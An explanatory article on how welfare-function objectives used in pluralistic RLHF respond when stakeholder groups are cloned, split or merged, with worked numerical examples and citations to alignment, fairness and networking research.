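# Manipulating aggregated AI objectives by splitting, cloning or merging stakeholder groups

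## How does an AI objective combine the interests of many groups?

Developers usually train one AI model to serve many people who want different things from it. Training tries to increase a single score, so someone has to choose a rule for combining many people's satisfaction into that score. Economists call such rules social welfare functions. Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have built several of them into language model training, often in versions that give extra weight to whoever the model serves worst.

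Any rule that combines the satisfaction of many groups into one objective needs a list of those groups, and that list can be manipulated. Listing a group twice, splitting it in two, or merging it with another may change the resulting model even if nobody's preferences have changed. How much a group gains or loses depends on the rule.

### From comparisons to a group's utility

Most developers bring human judgement into a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes its three steps. Developers first fine-tune a general model on good examples of the task. People then choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a number called its reward. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which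 a person picks the response whose reward is higher by d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model.

Fitting one reward model to everybody's choices combines their interests by a rule that nobody chose. When the choices come from an unrepresentative pool of contractors, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the trained model optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Half of a population values three options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. When their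 comparisons are pooled, every pair splits evenly, so the fitted reward cannot identify B as the compromise, and an arbitrary tie-break may give one half everything and the other half nothing. If one group is larger, its preferences prevail. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted a single reward model to simulated users from two groups. With equal numbers, it predicted both groups' choices about equally well (67% and 70%). At ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices correctly but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

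The remedy in this literature is to learn a separate reward function for each group before combining the groups' interests. A group's utility is then the average reward a model earns on that function, across prompts and the model's responses. Where the data describe individual members, the group's utility is usually the mean of theirs. For example, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, define a group's welfare as the average utility of the people in it. Each candidate model thus has a list of utilities, one per group.

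### The power-mean objective

A large share of the proposed rules belong to one family, the power means, which economists also call the isoelastic family. Let u₁ to uₙ be the utilities, all positive, and let w₁ to wₙ be weights that add up to 1. The power-mean objective is

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much inequality counts against a model. Values above 1 favour groups that are already well served, so designers who care about fairness keep p at 1 or below. Two groups with utilities of 0.2 and 0.8, each with a weight of one half, can illustrate three useful reference values of p.

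- At p = 1 the objective is the plain average, which economists call utilitarian: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.
- At p = 0 the formula itself breaks down, but its limit is the geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare: √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.
- As p goes to minus infinity, the objective becomes the minimum, 0.2. This is the egalitarian or max-min objective.

Intermediate values of p give intermediate scores; p = −1, the harmonic mean, gives 0.32. The family is also used outside language models. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses it to judge voting rules, and *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) uses it to choose the questions for a questionnaire that several populations must share.

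A score matters only when compared with another candidate's score. Suppose a rival model would give the same two groups 0.4 and 0.5. Its average is lower (0.45 against 0.5), but its geometric mean (0.45 against 0.4) and its minimum (0.4 against 0.2) are higher. With these weights, the rival scores higher once p falls below about 0.5.

### Units and weights

The calculation above assumed that there were two entries and that each deserved half the weight. A designer has to decide how many entries there are and how much weight each gets before p has any meaning.

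Choosing the entries requires deciding what counts as one stakeholder unit, which may be a person, an account or a group. Zhong and colleagues use the term "party" for either an individual or a stakeholder group with many people supplying its feedback. The data seldom determine which unit to use. Researchers can divide the respondents of a single survey by country, by age, or by age and gender together, and each division produces a different list of units. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of the field from Amazon, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that finer divisions leave fewer respondents in each group. This sets a statistical limit on how finely researchers can divide respondents, but it does not identify one correct list.

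The choice also determines whose dissatisfaction the formula can reflect. A group whose two members have utilities of 0.1 and 0.9 enters as a single utility of 0.5. This averaging makes a difference at any p below 1, but not when p is 1 and groups are weighted in proportion to their size, because the result is then the average over people.

For the weights there are two natural defaults. Equal group weights give every group the same say, whatever its size; headcount weights give each group a say in proportion to its members. Let the group at 0.2 have 10 members and the group at 0.8 have 90, and compare the two candidate models again:

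| Objective | First model (0.2 and 0.8) | Rival model (0.4 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, p = 1 | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| Equal weights, p = 0 | 0.40 | **0.45** |
| Headcount weights, p = 1 | **0.74** | 0.49 |
| Headcount weights, p = 0 | **0.70** | 0.49 |
| Either weighting, minimum | 0.20 | **0.40** |

When groups are weighted by headcount, the rival model no longer scores higher on the geometric mean, and it wins only once p drops to about −2.2. Two designers who agree on how much inequality matters can therefore train different models if one gives every group equal weight and the other weights groups by headcount.

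Neither equal weights nor headcount weights are neutral. Equal weights protect small groups by giving each person in the group of 10 nine times the influence of each person in the group of 90. Headcount weights treat people alike but leave a small minority with little influence unless p is very low. Zhong and colleagues use equal weights and call this "a modeling and normative choice". Lyu and colleagues also weight populations equally unless they say otherwise. Under that default, a study across states, such as theirs on tracking COVID-19 in 43 states, gives the smallest state as much influence as the largest.

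The max-min objective avoids the dispute over weights, since the minimum of a list does not depend on how the entries are weighted. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that weighted and unweighted objectives also have the same best solution when the exponent p is finite but low enough, provided that only one solution maximises the minimum. The max-min objective still depends on which groups are included.

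### The pull of a unit

Training proceeds by small steps, so what matters from moment to moment is how strongly the objective responds to a small gain for each unit. This response can be worked out in three lines of calculus. Write S for the sum inside the brackets, so that M = S^(1/p). A small rise in uᵢ changes S at the rate p·wᵢ·uᵢᵖ⁻¹. A small rise in S changes M at the rate (1/p)·S^(1/p − 1). Multiply the two, and the factors of p cancel:

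rate of change of M with uᵢ = wᵢ · uᵢᵖ⁻¹ · M¹⁻ᵖ

Lyu and colleagues state this result as a theorem. The last factor is the same for every unit, so it drops out of any comparison between them. A unit's pull is the remaining product, its weight times its utility to the power p − 1. By the chain rule, each training step combines the directions that would help each unit, in proportion to their pulls.

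At p = 1, a group's pull equals its weight, whatever its utility. When p is below 1, the exponent p − 1 is negative, so a group's pull grows as its utility falls. At p = 0, pull is weight divided by utility, so halving a group's utility doubles its pull. At p = −1, halving it quadruples the pull. If the groups with utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 have equal weights, the worse-off group has 4 times the pull of the other at p = 0, 16 times at p = −1 and 4,096 times at p = −5, and its share of the total pull approaches 100% as p goes to minus infinity.

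A group's influence on the objective depends on its weight multiplied by its need, so a large weight can count for more than a large need. If the worse-off group has 10 members and the other has 90, the worse-off group has less than half the other's influence at p = 0, and it has more influence only when p falls below about −0.58. Anyone hoping to steer the objective can therefore try to change the weight attached to their units or the utility that the formula records for them, and regrouping can change both.

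These ratios depend on a zero point for utility that is set by convention, because people's choices between responses reveal only differences in reward. The data fit equally well if any constant is added to all the rewards. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep utilities positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may select a different model. In the example, adding 1 to both utilities makes them 1.2 and 1.8, which shrinks the worse-off group's advantage in pull at p = 0 from a factor of 4 to 1.5.

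### Objectives that researchers have built

Four papers from 2024 established the usual approach. One of them, by Zhong and colleagues, applies the power mean directly, treating parties as units with equal weights and focusing on the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. Its method learns each party's reward from that party's own comparisons, then selects one model for everybody. It takes the list of parties as given and assumes that nobody answers strategically.

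*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts each of N human labellers as one unit with weight 1/N. Its rule applies the exponent to e raised to the reward and takes the logarithm at the end, so the plain average is at an exponent of 0, instead of 1 as in the power mean. Minus infinity still gives the minimum. Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect which model this rule chooses, but changing the units of measurement can. At an exponent of −1, a labeller at 0.2 has 1.8 times the influence of a labeller at 0.8, and doubling every reward raises that to 3.3. With the power mean, changing the units does not affect the choice, but adding a constant can. Each rule therefore depends on either the unit or the zero point of the rewards, and the labellers' comparisons alone determine neither.

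MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al.) infers groups from users' choices instead of starting with a list. It sorts users into a preset number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each user to the cluster whose reward function best predicts their choices, then refitting the reward functions, until the assignments stop changing. The objective treats each cluster as one unit, and training always targets whichever cluster is worst off, however few people it contains. In the paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge, the minority's win rate over the starting model was 60%, compared with 45% using a single reward model trained on data with a ten-to-one majority.

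Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use groups that the designer names in advance and train against the largest loss among them. The groups' weights shift during training towards those with the highest accumulated loss. The algorithm draws examples in proportion to group size but then divides by that size, so on average a big group gets no advantage from being big. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, now more often means Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method whose "groups", as Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, explain, are batches of generated responses and not groups of people.)

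Later work keeps the basic design and relaxes parts of it. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, let each group have its own exponent and its own weights over several goals, such as safety and helpfulness, and offer a way to optimise the result with less computation. They also propose to learn a goal's weight from how often people mention it in their feedback, so the weight is itself a count of reports. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, treat countries or demographic groups as units and count each once. They then adjust the weights by past scores, so that a group scoring 0.1 lower than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. On two opinion surveys and three small language models, this improved alignment with the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging, and in most set-ups it reduced overall alignment less than training on the minimum did.

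Ding and colleagues apply the idea to data collection instead of training. Their units are personas, which are profiles of individual users, and a persona's utility measures how accurately the training labels reflect that person's preferences. AI simulators supply most of the labels, and the method chooses whom to ask for the few human ones. It scores each query by multiplying the expected improvement by the persona's pull, with a small constant added to the utility, so pull helps determine who gets asked. Designers can also raise the weights of the people they care about most. In one setting, they doubled the weights of a chosen tenth of the personas and set the exponent to −5. With human labels for a fifth of the comparisons, the trained models recovered 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone.

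Brodkey and colleagues instead let the model give different groups different responses, which removes much of the need for compromise. They too require a list of groups before training starts, although the groups may overlap. Personalisation does not help with decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as a policy on which requests to refuse.

### Cloning, splitting and merging

Three moves change the list of units but leave preferences unchanged. Cloning adds units with the same preferences and utility as an existing unit. Splitting divides one group into several without adding people. Merging treats several groups as one without removing people.

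Splitting, cloning and merging differ from lying about what one wants, which the field has already studied. Park and colleagues show how a labeller who mildly favours one answer, at 60 to 40, can lift that answer's share of the combined opinion from a third to 60% under a max-min rule by reporting a more extreme view. Their remedy charges labellers for the effect of their reports on others, so that each does best by reporting honestly. But the scheme works on a fixed set of labellers, and a group can split in two without misreporting anything.

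Wu and Bodhwani discuss systems that predict a population's opinions by mixing several components, each representing one perspective. They observe that with equal weights "splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence", even though no one's opinion has changed. They add that weighting by population avoids this only if the components divide the population properly and the weights match the true shares. Their remark concerns predicted opinions, but the weights work the same way in a welfare objective. If three groups are weighted equally, each holds a third of the total weight. If one of them then splits in two and all four groups are weighted equally, its members hold half. Under headcount weights, the two new groups together hold the same share as the original group.

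## What does a group gain by duplicating itself?

Suppose a designer gives K groups equal weights of 1/K. If one group appears m times, the list has K + m − 1 entries, and that group holds m/(K + m − 1) of the total weight. Every other group's weight falls to 1/(K + m − 1). One extra entry raises a group's weight from 10% to 18% in a list of ten, and from 50% to 67% in a list of two. A group holds half the total weight once it appears K − 1 times, however many people the other groups contain.

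Exact copies have the same utility, so the power-mean formula treats them as one group with their combined weight. Replacing a group with m copies therefore multiplies its weight relative to every other group's by m, at any finite exponent. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) notes that a power mean changes in only one direction as a weight rises. Here, the mean moves towards the cloned group's utility, which favours candidate models that serve this group better than they serve the other groups.

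### From weight to outcome

What the extra weight buys depends on what one group's gain costs the others. The simplest case has two groups whose utilities must sum to 1. Let the first group appear m times and have utility u, which leaves 1 − u for the second. If one group had more pull than the other, shifting a little utility towards it would raise the score. At the best division the two pulls must therefore be equal:

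m · uᵖ⁻¹ = (1 − u)ᵖ⁻¹

Rearranging gives the ratio of the two utilities for any p below 1:

u / (1 − u) = m^(1/(1 − p))

When m = 1, the ratio is 1 and each group gets half. The next table shows the division when the first group appears three times. Its last column gives the number of entries the group would need to reach 90%, found by solving the same equation for m.

| Exponent p | Ratio of utilities | Cloned group | Other group | Entries needed for 90% |
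|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 75% | 25% | 9 |
| −1 | 1.73 | 63% | 37% | 81 |
| −5 | 1.20 | 55% | 45% | 531,441 |
| Minus infinity (max-min) | 1 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

At p = 1, the score rises as utility moves to the cloned group, so that group receives all of it. Without the copies, every division of the utility would score the same.

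In this example, the stronger the objective's inequality aversion, the less a group gains from copying itself. Entering a group three times triples its pull at every finite p. But as utility moves towards the cloned group, the other group becomes worse off and its pull grows too. At p = 0, the two pulls balance when the cloned group has 3 times the other group's utility. At p = −1, pull falls with the square of utility, so they balance at only 1.73 times.

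The p = 0 row has a counterpart in bargaining theory. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) equates the weights in this case with the parties' bargaining powers, and the economist Ehud Kalai derived unequal bargaining powers by replicating the bargainers.

### How the result depends on the trade-off

The table assumes that the groups exchange utility one for one. A different fixed rate would change the ratio of their utilities before copying, but copying would still multiply that ratio by m^(1/(1 − p)).

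Diminishing returns have a larger effect. Suppose the squares of the two utilities must sum to 1, so a compromise can give each group 0.71. The same calculation now gives a ratio of m^(1/(2 − p)). Entering one group three times raises its utility from 0.71 to 0.95 at p = 1, to 0.87 at p = 0 and to 0.82 at p = −1. One side no longer gets everything under the plain average (p = 1), though copying still gains the most there.

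When there are only a few candidate models, duplicating a group gains it nothing unless this reverses a ranking. In the earlier example, one model gives two groups utilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and its rival gives them 0.4 and 0.5. Under equal weights and p = 0, the rival wins. If the second group appears twice, the first model wins by 0.50 to 0.46, and the second group's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8. To reverse the ranking, the second group must appear 4 times at p = −1 and 105 times at p = −5. Under max-min, no number of copies reverses it.

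At p = 1, however, the second group has nothing to gain, because the first model wins without any copies. The first group does have a motive to copy itself, since appearing twice can secure it the rival model, which it would get at p = 0 without copying. So the pattern in the table does not always hold. Inequality aversion makes it harder for a group to gain by copying itself if it would end up better off than the people it takes from. But a badly served group may already get from inequality aversion what it would otherwise have gained by copying.

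### When each copy takes its own share

The analysis so far also assumes that one model behaviour serves all the copies at once. If each copy instead receives its own share of something divisible, max-min no longer resists duplication.

Network engineers met this problem when sharing out internet capacity. Kelly and Williams (2004), in *Fluid model for a network operating under a fair bandwidth-sharing policy*, analyse a rule from the same family as the power means, with a parameter α equal to 1 − p. Their formula raises a route's weight to the power 1/α, the same exponent as in the cloning formula. But the number of data flows on the route multiplies its allocation directly, whatever the value of α. On a single link with equal weights, a user with three flows therefore gets 75% of the capacity when competing with a user who has one, whether p is 0 or −5.

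In *Flow Rate Fairness*, Briscoe objects to max-min because customers who split their traffic among more flow identities get a larger total share. Customers can also collude. Three pairs of computers that relay parts of one another's traffic can make three flows look like nine, and an ordinary pair using the same link then gets about a third of what each colluding pair gets.

A group with more entries can draw more often on a divisible resource, such as a budget of computing time or human feedback. A language model that behaves the same way towards everyone can't be divided like this, because an answer that satisfies one copy of a group satisfies them all.

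### Why very low exponents ignore copies

Exact copies don't affect max-min because it doesn't use weights. The theorem by Ding and colleagues extends this result to some finite exponents, and its proof shows how low p has to be. The set of options must be finite, with a single best option under max-min. Let a be that option's minimum and b the highest minimum among the other options.

The proof compares two bounds. When p is negative, the best option is the one with the smallest weighted sum of utilities raised to the power p. For the max-min option this sum is at most aᵖ, because nobody has less than a. For any other option it is at least the smallest weight, w, times bᵖ, because somebody has b or less. The first bound lies below the second whenever

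p < −log(1/w) / log(a/b)

Below that threshold the weighted and unweighted objectives both select the max-min option. (Ding and colleagues add a constant to every utility, which a and b then include.)

The theorem concerns different weights on a fixed list of people. It also applies to exact copies that share one outcome, because these only change the weights. With K groups, one of them listed m times, the smallest weight is 1/(K + m − 1). In the example with two candidate models, a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, so if one group is listed three times, any p below −2 guarantees that copying has no effect. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so p = −10 is about low enough for a group listed a thousand times. The gap between the options matters more. If the second-best minimum were 0.39 instead of 0.2, p would have to be below about −55 for a group listed three times.

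When utility can be divided in any proportion, as in the table, other options come arbitrarily close to the max-min option, so the guarantee disappears and the cloned group keeps some advantage at every finite exponent. Training can usually adjust a model by small amounts, so a low exponent is more likely to shrink the gain from copying than to remove it.

Ding and colleagues define utility as label quality (one minus the average squared error of the labels), not how well the final model serves a person. The proof would work for any positive utilities, but the experiments test the effect of weights mainly on labels. The researchers doubled the weights for a random tenth of the personas, which is equivalent to listing each of those personas twice in an objective.

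At p = 1, the doubling raised label quality for the favoured tenth by 9 to 10 percentage points, and over a third of the human labels went to them. With the doubling and p = −5 combined, the favoured tenth ended only about 4 points above its level under the plain average, which fits the pattern in the table. The effect on trained models was much smaller. Across four settings of the weights and exponent, the models' scores for predicting the preferences of the people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points.

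Adding a second copy of a persona to the pool would differ from doubling its weight. In this set-up, each human label improves the record of only one persona, so the copy would need its own labels, and even a max-min rule would assign labels to it.

### Duplicated labels and duplicated people

A group can duplicate itself in two ways. It can get listed several times, for instance by registering two associations that represent the same members, or its members can open Sybil accounts that copy their own preferences. (Accounts that report invented preferences are a separate problem.) Which method works depends on how the designer sets the weights. In the next table, s is the group's initial share of all the people counted.

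| Move | Equal group weights | Headcount weights |
|---|---|---|
| The group's label appears m times | Weight rises from 1/K to m/(K + m − 1) | No change, if each person counts once |
| Every member runs m accounts | No change, if all the accounts stay in one group | Weight rises from s to ms/(1 + (m − 1)s) |

Under headcount weights, two labels for the same 10 people split those people's weight between them, provided the designer counts distinct people. Adding up the two membership lists would count the 10 people as 20. Sybil accounts inflate the headcount itself. If 10 people in a population of 100 run three accounts each, their group's weight rises from 10% to 25%.

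AI developers have used equal group weights. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a language model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. An algorithm sorted the voters into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, and kept the highest-scoring statements. For a fixed list of groups, this ranks statements in the same order as the geometric mean with equal weights.

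Duplicating a group's label could change such a ranking. Suppose that 90% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 80% and 85% agree with another. The second statement scores slightly higher, at 0.680 against 0.675. If the larger group appeared twice, its rates would be squared in the product, and the first statement would win by 0.61 to 0.54.

Voters could not easily bring this about, because the algorithm grouped people by how similarly they voted and would normally put exact copies in the same group. Huang and colleagues did merge similar statements by hand so that no idea would gain weight by appearing more often.

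Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used a max-min rule to draft guidelines for AI assistants. They favoured proposals with the highest agreement in the population segment that liked them least. Two proposals on vaccine information each had 55% support overall. Across the segments for age, religion and sex, the lowest support for one was 46%, among people under 34. The lowest for the other was 51%, so it ranked higher on those segments. Listing the under-34s five times would not change either minimum.

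Duplication can still affect a max-min rule when only part of a group copies itself, because the rule ignores the size of each segment but depends on the average inside it. That consultation had 82 participants under 34. If supporters of the first proposal had added 20 accounts to that segment, agreement in it would have risen from 46% to about 57%.

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, so it has no group labels to duplicate, but it is vulnerable to duplicated people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a result that assumes each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and prompts have the same distribution in training and in use. Under those assumptions, a model fitted to pooled comparisons gives each person the expected utility they would get from a lottery that draws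 a labeller for each query and follows that labeller's choice.

A person's influence in this lottery is their share of the labels. If one camp supplies three of every four labels on a disputed question, the model in effect gives that camp's preferred response 75% of the time, the same share that three entries receive at p = 0. This holds when the model samples responses according to the fitted probabilities, but a model optimised to give only the highest-scoring response would give the larger camp's preferred response every time.

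Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, when labellers answer without random error, nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. This result assumes that each labeller's share of the labels is fixed. Someone who opens a second account and labels as much from it can almost double their influence while answering honestly in both.

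## What changes when a group is split or merged along real differences?

Copying a group changes only its weight, because every copy has the same utility. But in most real groups, a model serves some members better than others. Splitting or merging such groups changes the utilities in the formula, which can shift influence even when nobody gains weight. Weighting groups by headcount isolates this effect, because the parts of a split group together weigh as much as the whole did.

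Suppose group A has 40% of the people and an average utility of 0.5, while group B has the other 60% and an average utility of 0.8. Group A consists of A1, which has 10% of all the people and a utility of 0.2, and A2, which has 30% and a utility of 0.6. The exponent p is −1, so a unit's pull is its weight divided by the square of its utility.

| Unit | Weight | Utility | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as one unit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.60 |
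| A1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.50 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

Splitting A into two units raises its share of the total pull from 63% to 78%, although nobody's utility has changed. The two parts have a combined pull of 3.33.

The extra pull affects which compromises can result from training. Suppose a change raises the utility of everyone in A by a small amount and lowers the utility of everyone in B by some multiple of that amount. With A undivided, the change improves the objective as long as the multiple is below 1.7. After the split, that limit rises to 3.6.

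### Why dividing a group raises its pull

The increase follows from Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its heights at several points is at least its height at the average of those points. Pull per unit of weight is utility to the power p − 1, and this curve bends upwards whenever p is below 1.

When A is one unit, the formula averages its members' utilities first and then applies the curve, which gives 1/0.5² = 4. When A is two units, the formula applies the curve to each part, which gives 1/0.2² = 25 for A1 and 1/0.6² = 2.78 for A2. A quarter of A's members belong to A1, so the average is ¼ × 25 + ¾ × 2.78 = 8.33. Multiplying by A's weight of 0.4 gives a pull of 1.6 when A is one unit and 3.33 when it is two.

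If both parts were equally well off, the order of these steps would not matter. With A1 and A2 both at 0.5, their pulls would be 0.1 × 4 and 0.3 × 4, which add up to the original 1.6. At p = 1 the curve is flat, so splitting has no effect whatever the utilities are. The effect grows roughly with the square of the gap between the parts when the gap is modest. Splitting a group into halves at 0.45 and 0.55 adds 3% to its pull, while halves at 0.3 and 0.7 add 64%.

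### Who gains from a split

Before the split, A1 and A2 influence the objective only through A's average, so each part's share of A's pull is proportional to its number of members. The next table shows each part's share of the total pull before and after the split.

| Exponent p | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% → 28.6% | 38.7% → 28.6% | 48.4% → 42.9% |
| −1 | 15.8% → 58.5% | 47.3% → 19.5% | 36.9% → 22.0% |
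| −5 | 22.9% → 99.4% | 68.8% → 0.4% | 8.2% → 0.1% |
| Minus infinity (max-min) | 25% → 100% | 75% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Only A1 gains from the split. A2 loses more than B does, because A1's low utility had lowered group A's average, which gave A2 more influence. If A1 and A2 want different things from the model, A2's members, who make up three quarters of A, have a reason to oppose the split, even though it raises A's combined share.

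If A1 and A2 instead want the same things, a change that helps A1 also helps A2, so A2 benefits when the objective accepts larger losses for B to help A1. A group with shared interests can therefore gain by listing its worst-served members separately, whereas one with internal conflicts may prefer to keep them in the group's average.

Low exponents make both effects larger. At p = −5, A1 has nearly all the influence after the split, although it contains only a tenth of the people. Headcount weights do little to prevent this when a small part's own utility is low enough.

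### What a merger hides

Merging A1 and A2 reverses the example, cutting their combined pull from 3.33 to 1.6. It also removes any protection for A1 against losses that A2's gains can offset. Suppose a new version of the model cuts A1's utility from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises A2's from 0.6 to 0.64. Group A's average rises from 0.5 to ¼ × 0.1 + ¾ × 0.64 = 0.505, so the objective's score rises from 0.645 to 0.648.

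With A1 and A2 listed separately, the same change lowers the score from 0.571 to 0.451. No gain for A2 alone could make up for A1's loss. At p = −1, the best model has the smallest sum of each group's weight divided by its utility. After the change, A1 alone contributes 1 to this sum, as much as A1 and A2 together did before, when each contributed 0.5.

A merger can also misdirect help meant for the worse-off group. Suppose training could move utility freely between people while keeping the population's average at 0.68. With A1, A2 and B as separate units, the best result is 0.68 for everyone. With A1 and A2 merged into A, a model that leaves A1 at 0.2, raises A2 to 0.84 and lowers B to 0.68 gets the same top score, even though all the utility taken from B goes to A2.

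Algorithmic fairness researchers call a related problem fairness gerrymandering. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate it with a population divided evenly by race and gender and a classifier that approves all black men and all white women but nobody else. The classifier approves half of each race and half of each gender, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. Such patterns may be deliberate or accidental. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) traces them to the use of group averages, which let high scores for some members compensate for low scores for others.

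In political philosophy, John Rawls's difference principle faces a version of this problem. It holds that institutions should promote the interests of the least advantaged group, not just those of the single worst-off person. Rawls admitted that defining this group was a serious difficulty and that any definition would be partly ad hoc. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, show that a principle that adds up benefits within the group can leave the worst-off person with less. For example, if it counts each person's benefits up to a fixed cutoff of 10, it ranks giving three people 1, 10 and 10 (a total of 21) above giving them 2, 9 and 9 (a total of 20), although the worst-off person gets half as much.

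Tungodden and Vallentyne also prove that some other definitions of the least advantaged group rule this out. Among other conditions, the cutoff for membership must depend on the distribution of benefits, so that people enter or leave the group as their position changes. This offers little protection when AI training uses demographic groups, because A1's members stay in group A however badly the model treats them.

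### Pooling opinions before measuring utility

So far, merging has meant averaging the utilities of a group's parts. Some systems instead pool people's opinions and then measure how well the model matches the pool, which can hide even more. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally weighted groups, where 80% of people in the first group and 20% in the second prefer a certain answer. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The true and predicted shares for the whole population are both 50%, so the match is perfect, but the prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

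If utility is one minus this error, each group has a utility of 0.4. Averaging these utilities would also give the merged group 0.4. Pooling the groups' opinions before calculating utility gives it 1, so the merged group appears perfectly served even though neither original group is.

Wu, Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of cancellation in real data in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026). Their system simulates perspectives from many demographic groups to predict how a country's population will answer survey questions. They used individual survey records to reconstruct the true answers for 79% of those groups. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the system's average error was 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for subgroups.

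The country figures therefore made the system look somewhat more accurate than it was for subgroups, though the difference was far smaller than in the hypothetical example. Country and subgroup accuracy were also strongly correlated (0.80). Small samples may explain part of the difference, since a few respondents represent their subgroup's opinions only roughly.

### Who gains from a merger

When two groups merge, members of the better-off group always gain pull and members of the worse-off group always lose it, because a person's pull within a group depends on the group's average, and the merged average lies between the original two. People who can choose a partner group would therefore want to merge with one worse off than themselves. For example, if B merged with A1, B's pull would rise from 0.94 to 1.18, and A1's would fall from 2.5 to 0.2.

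A merger can also benefit groups outside it. Merging A1 and A2 raises B's share of the total pull from 22% to 37%, because the objective no longer responds to A1's low utility.

The system's operator has a different reason to prefer coarse groups. Merging A1 and A2 raises the model's score from 0.571 to 0.645 without further training, and under max-min the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. An operator who has to report such a score can improve it by changing the list of groups. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a similar practice, in which developers publish only the fairness measures on which an algorithm does well, or base a general claim of fairness on one deliberately narrow test.

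Outside auditors may struggle to find what a merger has hidden. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching a rich set of subgroups for unfair treatment is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning methods can often do the search. The researchers used simple regression to check subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. But an auditor can search only if the data include the attributes that separate A1 from A2.

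### Merging to get usable samples

Researchers often merge groups because small groups give unreliable estimates. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) document their choices in unusual detail in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They adapted language models to 13 demographic groups, using answers to Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion. To find each group's most common answer reliably, they used a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it.

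The surveys recorded six levels of education, five income bands and six marital statuses. Zhao and colleagues reduced each set to three groups. They put divorced, separated and widowed people in one group, and all households with incomes of $75,000 or more in another. They counted independents who leaned towards a party as its supporters and dropped people who leaned towards neither. They acknowledge that a reader sees 13 groups "and not the respondents who fit none of them".

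Each group was then represented only by its most common answer. If 55% of a group choose one answer and 45% another, the second answer appears in the training data as one to avoid. This discards more information than averaging, because an average would change with the size of the minority.

Zhao and colleagues build a separate version of the model for each group, so they don't weigh their categories against each other in a welfare objective. But a designer who used the same categories as stakeholder units would also merge the same groups. If the model served widowed people badly and divorced people well, the objective would include only their combined average.

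Keeping every combination of these categories separate would require far more data. Two political groups, two genders and three groups each for education, income and marital status make 108 combinations. To have more than 30 respondents in each, a survey would need at least 3,348 answers to every question, even if respondents were spread evenly. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

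Algorithms that infer groups from preferences can merge people too. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of clusters at two in their larger experiments. They had built the data from exactly two kinds of simulated user, so the method eventually sorted everyone correctly. With a third kind, two clusters would have forced some users with different preferences to share a reward function.

### Small groups and chance

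Finer groups carry the opposite risk, since the objective may respond to differences that do not exist. Suppose researchers survey 25 people from each of 16 groups. The true average utility is 0.5 in every group, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Each group's average score has a standard error of 0.25/√25 = 0.05. The lowest of the 16 averages will typically be about 1.77 standard errors below the true value, or near 0.41.

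A max-min objective would put all its weight on the group whose average happens to be lowest, although the model serves that group as well as any other. With 4 groups of 100 people, the lowest average would typically be about 0.47, and with 40 groups of 10 it would be about 0.33. Chance differences have less effect when the exponent is closer to 1. At p = −1, a group that scores 0.41 by chance gets about one and a half times the influence that its true utility warrants.

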